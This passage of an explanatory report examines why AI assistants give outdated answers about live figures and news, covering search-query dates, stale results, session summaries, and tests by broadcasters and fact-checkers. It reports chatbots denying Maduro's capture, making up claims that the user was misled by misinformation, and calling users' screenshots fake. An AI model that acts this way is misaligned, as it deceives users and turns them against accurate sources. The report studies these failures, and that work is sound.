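tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches,

and divide the total by the number of correct responses. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, this cost almost tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a percentage point. A developer who responds by making a model generally more reluctant to search will save money on such questions, but the model may also skip some searches for prices. A better rule would make live figures an exception.

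### The date in the query

A search for the wrong date can return an accurate figure for that date. The risk is highest when the model adds a year from its weights to the query, because that year is often already over. Giving the model a tool that returns today's date may not help, since most models in the Vietnamese test never called theirs.

Amani and colleagues rated how precisely each query specified a time. A query with no time reference got 1, "latest" got 2, "today" got 3, a month such as "June 2026" got 4, and an exact date got 5. When an assistant searched several times for one message, its later queries tended to be more precise about time, place and names.

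The scale measures how precise a query is, but not whether its date is right. On October 7, 2026, "Tencent share price June 2025" would score higher than "Tencent share price today", although only the second is a search for the current price. If the model isn't sure of the year, it should leave the year out.

The study also traced where the words in each query came from. Most came from the conversation, and only a small share seemed to come from the model's weights, though that share grew in later searches. Later queries could also pick up words from earlier results, most often with Grok. An old date could enter a query from the weights or from earlier results. If the first results are mostly articles from 2025, for example, the model may add "2025" to its next query and get more of them. Amani and colleagues did not count how often the dates in queries were wrong.

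### The age of the results

Even a good query can return old pages. ChatGPT's searches returned about 14 pages per query on average, and it made about three queries for each message that needed a search, or some 43 pages in all. DeepSeek's returned about five per query. Reddit and YouTube ranked high in the results for ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, but were absent from Claude's. A forum post that mentions a share price gives the price on the day someone wrote it, and the post can stay online for years.

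A web page can also have several dates. Suppose a newspaper article from Wednesday morning reports Tencent's closing price from Tuesday, and a search service copies the article on Wednesday afternoon. The price is still Tuesday's, and a model that looks only at the publication date will make it seem a day newer. Over a weekend or a holiday, the gap can be several days.

Dating each result may not be enough. In the Vietnamese test, date labels did little to stop small models from using outdated passages. A price service avoids much of this problem if it returns the time of the last trade with each price, because the model then has one figure and one relevant date. The software could also reject results that are too old before passing them to the model.

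### From the results to the reply

After finding the right figure, the model still has to use it. Amani and colleagues split replies into single claims, checked them against the pages the assistant had found, and found that at least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any of them. These claims may have come from the model's weights, so a reply could cite a fresh page in one sentence and give an old price in the next. In ChatGPT's replies, unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims immediately followed by a supporting citation.

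However, this method works poorly for live figures. The researchers checked the pages after the conversations, and by then a price page would show a newer price. A figure the model had copied correctly could therefore count as unsupported.

Many other claims were supported only by pages the assistant had found but not cited. These made up 14 to 53 percent of claims, depending on whether the assistant was ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Users have no link for checking how old the figures in these claims are. Citations were especially rare in the Grok conversations, which averaged 0.7 per reply that used search, compared with about four for ChatGPT.

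The user also can't tell from a link alone how old the price was when the model read it, because the page may have changed since. The reply should include the date, and for a share price the time, as in "$41.26 at the close on October 6". Unlike "$41.26 now", that remains true after the price moves.

### Figures that age during a conversation

A figure can also go out of date after a successful lookup. If a model fetches Tencent's share price at ten in the morning and the user asks again at two, the old price is still in the conversation and the model can repeat it without searching again.

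How quickly this matters depends on the figure. The table is based on the 30 percent annual volatility used earlier and about 1,640 trading hours in a year. For the soccer score, it is based on the earlier total of 2.7 goals per 90 minutes.

| Time since the lookup | Typical change in a share price | Chance that a soccer score has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5% | 59% |
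| One hour | 0.7% | 83% |

These ages count only minutes of trading or play. An hour-old share price is good enough for most conversations, though not for placing an order. A half-hour-old soccer score is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tests whether models call a tool again when people would want them to. Information can change within seconds or minutes in 22 of its 76 situations, such as stock markets and auctions. It changes from time to time in 25, such as bookings and weather forecasts, and hardly changes in the other 29, such as regulations and archives.

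In a typical test, the model has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer if it is still current. The user may repeat the first request or ask the model to compare two things it looked up at different times. If those are two share prices, one company could seem to have gained on the other only because its price is newer.

The researchers wrote example conversations by hand, used GPT-4o to generate more, and kept 1,864 after checking them. They made three versions of each, with a small, medium or large time gap before the last question. The length of each gap depended on the situation, because an hour matters more in a stock market than in an archive.

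At least five people judged each version. They could choose a direct answer (0 points), lean toward a direct answer (1), lean toward calling a tool (2), or choose the tool (3). The researchers kept only the 3,016 versions with an average below 0.5 or above 2.5 and excluded the other 46 percent. The test therefore leaves out cases where people were unsure or disagreed. It also measures what people wanted the model to do, which can differ from whether the old figure was still correct.

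The score averages two rates:

½ × (share of calls when people wanted a call + share of direct answers when people wanted a direct answer).

A model would score 50 percent by always calling the tool or by never calling it. Without timestamps, the models couldn't tell how much time had passed, and the best of the 18 scored just over 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3, so newer ones may do better.

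Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, both when people wanted a call and when they didn't. For live figures, an unnecessary call is usually less harmful than a missed one. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. They may have been using the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed, which would fail when a user asks for a price, leaves for a day and returns with a second question.

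Qwen3's written reasoning suggests that it often ignored the time. Fewer than 4 percent of its reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and fewer than 16 percent used any word about time. Telling the models how much time had passed helped little, so their difficulty wasn't just in subtracting one time from another.

A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the other models. Training worked much better. When the researchers trained several small open models to prefer the choices people had made, the models' scores rose sharply, even in situations they had not seen during training.

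Long automated tasks create a similar risk when one session passes its results to the next. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source assistant that can work for several hours on programming and other tasks. When a session runs out of room, the model writes a chronological summary of what it did and why, and a new session continues from that summary with instructions not to redo completed work.

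This saves time in programming, where a finished file usually stays finished, but it could cause trouble with a live figure. The published instructions for the summary call for the order of the steps but not the time of each one. If the model looked up an exchange rate in the first session, it could treat the lookup as done in the next and use the same rate hours later. The software could prevent this by saving the time with each figure and making the model fetch the figure again after a set period.

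## Documented harms of outdated answers

A stale answer, such as an old exchange rate, causes harm only when someone acts on it. In a *recorded loss*, a user acted on a stale answer and lost money, time or something else. Most of the published evidence is weaker. Typically, a journalist or researcher asks a question with a known answer and the assistant gets it wrong, which shows that the error occurs but harms nobody. Other harms, such as a missed flight, are plausible but undocumented.

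Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, makes a similar distinction for AI-generated fakes in *What's the harm?* (2026). Such fakes now account for nearly a quarter of its fact checks, but the charity asks separately how many cause harm. One of its criteria is whether people who believe a fake can act on it.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours later, and outlets including Fortune (2026) reported it the same day.

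The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, quotes a Wired account by the magazine's executive editor, Brian Barrett, who asked several chatbots about the news that morning. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. It attributed Barrett's supposed confusion to "sensational headlines", "social media misinformation" and a mix-up between sanctions and military action. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, replied that no credible reporting supported the question and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

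The two wrong replies mixed stale and invented content. The claim that Maduro was president and free had been true the day before, but the explanation of how the user had become confused was made up. That explanation may have been more harmful than the stale claim, because checking the news is the easiest way to catch an outdated answer about current events, and both replies gave the user a reason to distrust the news.

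Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Marcus got correct answers from ChatGPT a couple of hours later. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that ChatGPT kept denying the events for most of the day. It also mentions forum users who showed chatbots screenshots of the news and were told the screenshots were fake, much as Gemini 3 had dismissed Karpathy's evidence about the date. A reporter for the Indian outlet Republic World (2026) later asked four assistants the same questions.

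| Test | Denied or doubted the capture | Confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett, January 3 | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Claude, Google's chatbot |
| Marcus, a couple of hours later | – | ChatGPT |
| Republic World, published January 5 | ChatGPT, which found reports but called them speculative | Gemini, Grok, Perplexity |

These are a handful of conversations, and nobody controlled for product version or the exact wording of the question, but they show that the same product could give opposite answers within a short time. None of the accounts names anyone who acted on a denial.

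### Was the training cutoff to blame?

Marcus told Barrett that language models are "inevitably stuck in the past, tied to when they are trained". None of the four assistants' weights could contain that morning's news of the capture, so this limitation can't explain why only Claude and Google's chatbot were right.

The difference must have arisen after the question came in. An assistant may have failed to search, found the wrong pages, or found the right ones and rejected their information. Marcus's full explanation allows for this, since he also calls models deeply limited in their ability to search the web and think critically. He points out that Perplexity missed accurate reports that were already online when Barrett asked. The training cutoff was therefore necessary but not sufficient for the failure.

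The date in Perplexity's reply, "late 2025", is probably later than its model's training cutoff, so it may have come from a search result. If so, information only days or weeks old made the answer completely wrong. ChatGPT may not have searched at all. Levante-EMV suggests that the free version sometimes skips the search to save time, but gives no evidence for this. But in Republic World's test, ChatGPT found reports and its answer still cast doubt on them, so a missing search can't fully explain the errors.

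Training against misinformation may have contributed. Perplexity objected to the "premise" of the question, and developers want models to reject false premises. But a model with no live data can't distinguish a real event after its cutoff from a hoax, because both contradict its training documents, and a dramatic event contradicts them more than a dull one. Such a model should search before denying that an event happened. If it can't search, it can truthfully reply that it has no information about the past few months.

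Marcus thinks OpenAI had patched the problem by the time he tried it, and that AI companies constantly make such repairs by hand. More articles may instead have reached ChatGPT's search index by then. His few trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What 22 broadcasters found

The Maduro case shows how an outdated answer can happen, but not how often. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of chatbots and news. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 news questions in late May and early June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of fact from opinion. Answers to extra questions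 on local issues brought the total collected to 3,113.

Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing affected 31 percent of answers, inaccuracy 20 percent, and missing context 14 percent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30 to 37 percent. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions.

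The 45 percent figure is a poor measure of outdated information, because a current answer could still count against the assistant for lacking a link. The 20 percent figure for accuracy is closer, but it combines outdated facts with invented details and other errors, and the published headline figures don't separate them. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that outdated information was one of the most common problems but gives no percentage. Outdated information therefore caused serious factual errors in at most about one in five answers, and probably far fewer.

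The EBU's companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) shows why the precise share of outdated answers would be hard to calculate. One of its eight types of inaccuracy is information that "may have been true in the past" but no longer is, yet related errors appear under other headings. In June 2025, Copilot wrote that two NASA astronauts were expected back in February of that year, although they had already returned. The toolkit lists this error under chronology. ChatGPT wrote that Shropshire and parts of Dorset required farmers to keep poultry indoors because of bird flu, which the toolkit lists under invented facts. The BBC's reviewer noted that Shropshire had no such order on the day of the answer, which leaves open whether it had one earlier.

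In the clearest examples, the assistant misused its search results. Asked "Who is the Pope?" in May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, although the page it cited correctly named Leo XIV. Copilot and Gemini also named Francis when Dutch broadcasters asked them, according to RNZ. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024.

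Changing facts also seem to have been a factor, judging by which questions caused trouble. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The toll rose for weeks after the earthquake struck in late March, so many online articles give earlier, lower figures. But 40 percent of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator also had a significant problem, and the difficulty there had little to do with outdated information.

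The study may overstate the problem for ordinary users because each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few people write this, and it may have steered assistants toward an old article from that broadcaster when a newer one was available elsewhere. The results are also from mid-2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent in this one.

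That first study had already found stale answers about politicians. According to Tech.co's *Study*, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister after he lost office, and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister 18 months after she left. The EBU hoped to continue its research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

### When the falsehood is new

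In a trial published in August, Full Fact (2026) counted 39 major errors by chatbots over five months, and most had a cause other than old training data. The fact checkers asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and footage of wars. The chatbots accepted fakes as real or misidentified what a video showed.

More recent information doesn't necessarily prevent such an error. If someone made a fake image that morning, the search results may consist mostly of posts that spread it. The chatbots also made errors after Full Fact had published its own article on the same claim, when current, correct information was already online, as it was in the Maduro case.

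Search can even increase the number of false answers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with claims it knows to be false. Its audits of ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025 gave the following results, which The Decoder links to the addition of live web search.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
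| Remaining answers | 51% | 65% |

In the remaining answers, the chatbot presumably rejected the false claim. Answers that rejected the claim and answers that repeated it both became more common because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. Among the prompts they did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent, a smaller increase than the doubling in the headline figure. These percentages apply to prompts built around falsehoods and can't be used as error rates for ordinary questions about the news.

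A developer who tries to reduce stale answers may therefore replace some of them with newer errors. This can still be worthwhile for a share price or the name of a pope, because few people fake these, but it is less worthwhile for a rumor about a war.

### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a more direct test for outdated answers. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the charity put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day and scored the replies on five criteria, including timeliness, which covers whether a reply acknowledges that the model's knowledge may be out of date. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

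TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster, gives several examples from the five models in the test, which were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok:

- Asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. In some replies, Gemini and Claude gave the old rate as the current one.
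- On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Asked when England last won a major soccer trophy, several models correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.

A model's weights rarely change from one day to the next, so the correct soccer answer on one day suggests that the assistant could have given it on the other. The wrong answer more likely came from a skipped search, different search results, or randomness in how the model picks its words. One correct answer therefore gives a user little assurance that the next will be correct.

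In the same test, Gemini made an error that looks like a stale answer, although its figures were only days old. On August 4, it reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to August 1. The subtraction is right, but the result covers the wrong period because it still includes the arrivals on August 1.

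Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, considers the tone the main problem, because a chatbot gives correct and outdated answers with equal confidence. He wants AI companies to make their models check live official sources for facts that depend on the date.

### Money, travel and health

Some widely reported errors in practical advice are poor examples of outdated answers. The British consumer organization Which? tested AI tools with 40 questions and found mistakes about the annual limit on payments into an Isa, a tax-free savings account. That limit had been £20,000 since 2017, so old training data is an unlikely cause, and a more recent model might have made the same mistakes. A saver who pays in too much can still face tax problems.

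PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site, tested five chatbots and found that all of them gave some wrong share and cryptocurrency prices, with Gemini the worst. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* attributes these errors to a lack of real-time data. Claude also described the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as registered with Britain's financial regulator, which had ordered it in 2021 to stop regulated activities. Raconteur calls this kind of information "outdated or incorrect", and it isn't clear which applies here. A comparison site has something to gain from showing that chatbots are unreliable, so its ranking of the models deserves little weight. The finding that all five gave some wrong prices is easier to believe, because assistants often answer without looking up current data.

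In the same 40-question test by Which?, Copilot wrongly wrote that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if an airline cancels or delays a flight. Meta's assistant got both the time limits and the amounts of compensation wrong. ChatGPT wrote that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to the Schengen area, but that rule covers travelers who need a visa, and British residents don't. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT was using an old rule.

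Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test in which the Open Data Institute, a British research body, sent models more than 22,000 prompts about public services, on matters such as taxes and benefits. Many answers were correct, but the models rarely indicated when they lacked information. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. This rule seems more likely to be invented than outdated, and someone who believed it could pay for unnecessary legal help.

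The best health example comes from the broadcasters' study. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006, according to Gizmodo. The answer was about 19 years out of date and could give false reassurance, though it is hard to see what a reader would do differently. The larger audits of medical answers don't measure outdated information separately. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) covers accuracy, references and readability, so its "half" includes many answers whose problems are unrelated to outdated information.

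In all these areas, testers found wrong answers that a person could act on. The old asylum rate and the 2006 vaccine trial are clearly stale, and the share prices probably are. The other wrong answers may come from invented rules, misread sources or mistakes about who a rule applies to.

### Has anyone recorded a loss?

None of these tests included a follow-up of users who relied on a wrong answer. The closest thing to a recorded loss is the Cursor user who had to track down wrong dates in several files. That harm is real but small, and the evidence for it is the user's own post.

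Larger losses may happen without being documented. Someone who sells shares at a bad moment after reading an old price may never learn that the price was old. If they do, they may not report it because they are embarrassed or blame themselves, and the only record is a private conversation. Raconteur reports a Lloyds Bank estimate that more than 28 million British adults used chatbots for financial guidance within a year. Nobody has measured what share of them acted on a stale figure, but one in a thousand would be more than 28,000 people.

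Outdated answers may also harm news organizations. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. When Copilot gives NATO's old membership and links to CBC, some readers may blame CBC, even though its article was correct when published. But people's predictions about their own trust are weaker evidence than a measured fall in readership.

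Researchers could look for losses directly by asking people who donate their chat histories which answers they acted on, and comparing those answers with the correct figures for that day. This would also show how often users catch errors in time, which tests by journalists can't show.

### What makes a stale answer more harmful

A rough formula helps to compare cases:

expected loss = number of uses × chance that the figure is wrong enough to matter × chance that nobody notices in time × cost that nobody can reverse.

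Answers about fast-changing figures are more likely to be out of date, but people also tend to be more likely to check them. A share price goes out of date within minutes, but most people know this and may look at their broker's screen before they trade. Answers about slowly changing figures can still be dangerous, even if they are wrong less often, because people have less reason to doubt them. For example, an asylum seeker who reads that a benefit rate updated once a year is £8.86 instead of £9.95 would underestimate the payment by about 11 percent and might not question an underpayment.

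Checking a source exposes an outdated answer only if the source is current, so readers have to look at its date as well as its contents. Anyone who opened a news site on January 3 could see that ChatGPT was wrong about Maduro, but Copilot's source on NATO was an article that agreed with its wrong answer. Many people won't check at all. Just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly, finds that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or consider the system's judgment better than their own.

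Whether an action can be undone matters most when the decision is urgent. A traveler who plans a budget with an old exchange rate can correct it at the airport, but one who relies on an old entry rule may learn of the change at the check-in desk, when it is too late to apply for a visa. An order to buy shares falls between these cases. The exchange fills it at the current price, whatever the chatbot wrote. The harm comes earlier, when the old figure makes the purchase look like a good idea. Anthropic's rule against giving children's medicine doses from memory is consistent with treating irreversible harm differently.

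| Stale answer | Would the user expect a change? | Could the user check in time? | Could the user undo the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price before a trade | Yes | Yes, on a broker's screen | Partly, by trading back at a cost |
| Weekly benefit rate | Often not | Yes, on a government website | Often, by asking for the difference |
| Entry rule, read on the day of a flight | Often not | Yes, but too late to get a visa | No |
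| Evacuation warning | Yes | Perhaps not, if networks fail | No |

The last two rows describe plausible harms, not documented cases. The evacuation warning is the most dangerous, because an answer that was right an hour ago could keep someone in a place they need to leave.

Whether a person sees the figure before a program uses it can matter more than the other factors. Suppose an online shop's software asks a model for an exchange rate and uses it to convert 200 orders a day, averaging $50 each. If the rate is 10 percent too low, a typical error for a rate that is 18 months old, the shop loses $5 on each order, or $1,000 a day. If the accountant notices after a month, the shop has lost about $30,000. A person who used the same rate to plan a $1,000 holiday would be wrong by $100, once, and would find out when they first exchanged money.

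The shop's errors don't cancel out, because every order uses the same wrong rate. The model may well have warned that the rate could be out of date, but software that extracts only the number from the reply discards the warning.
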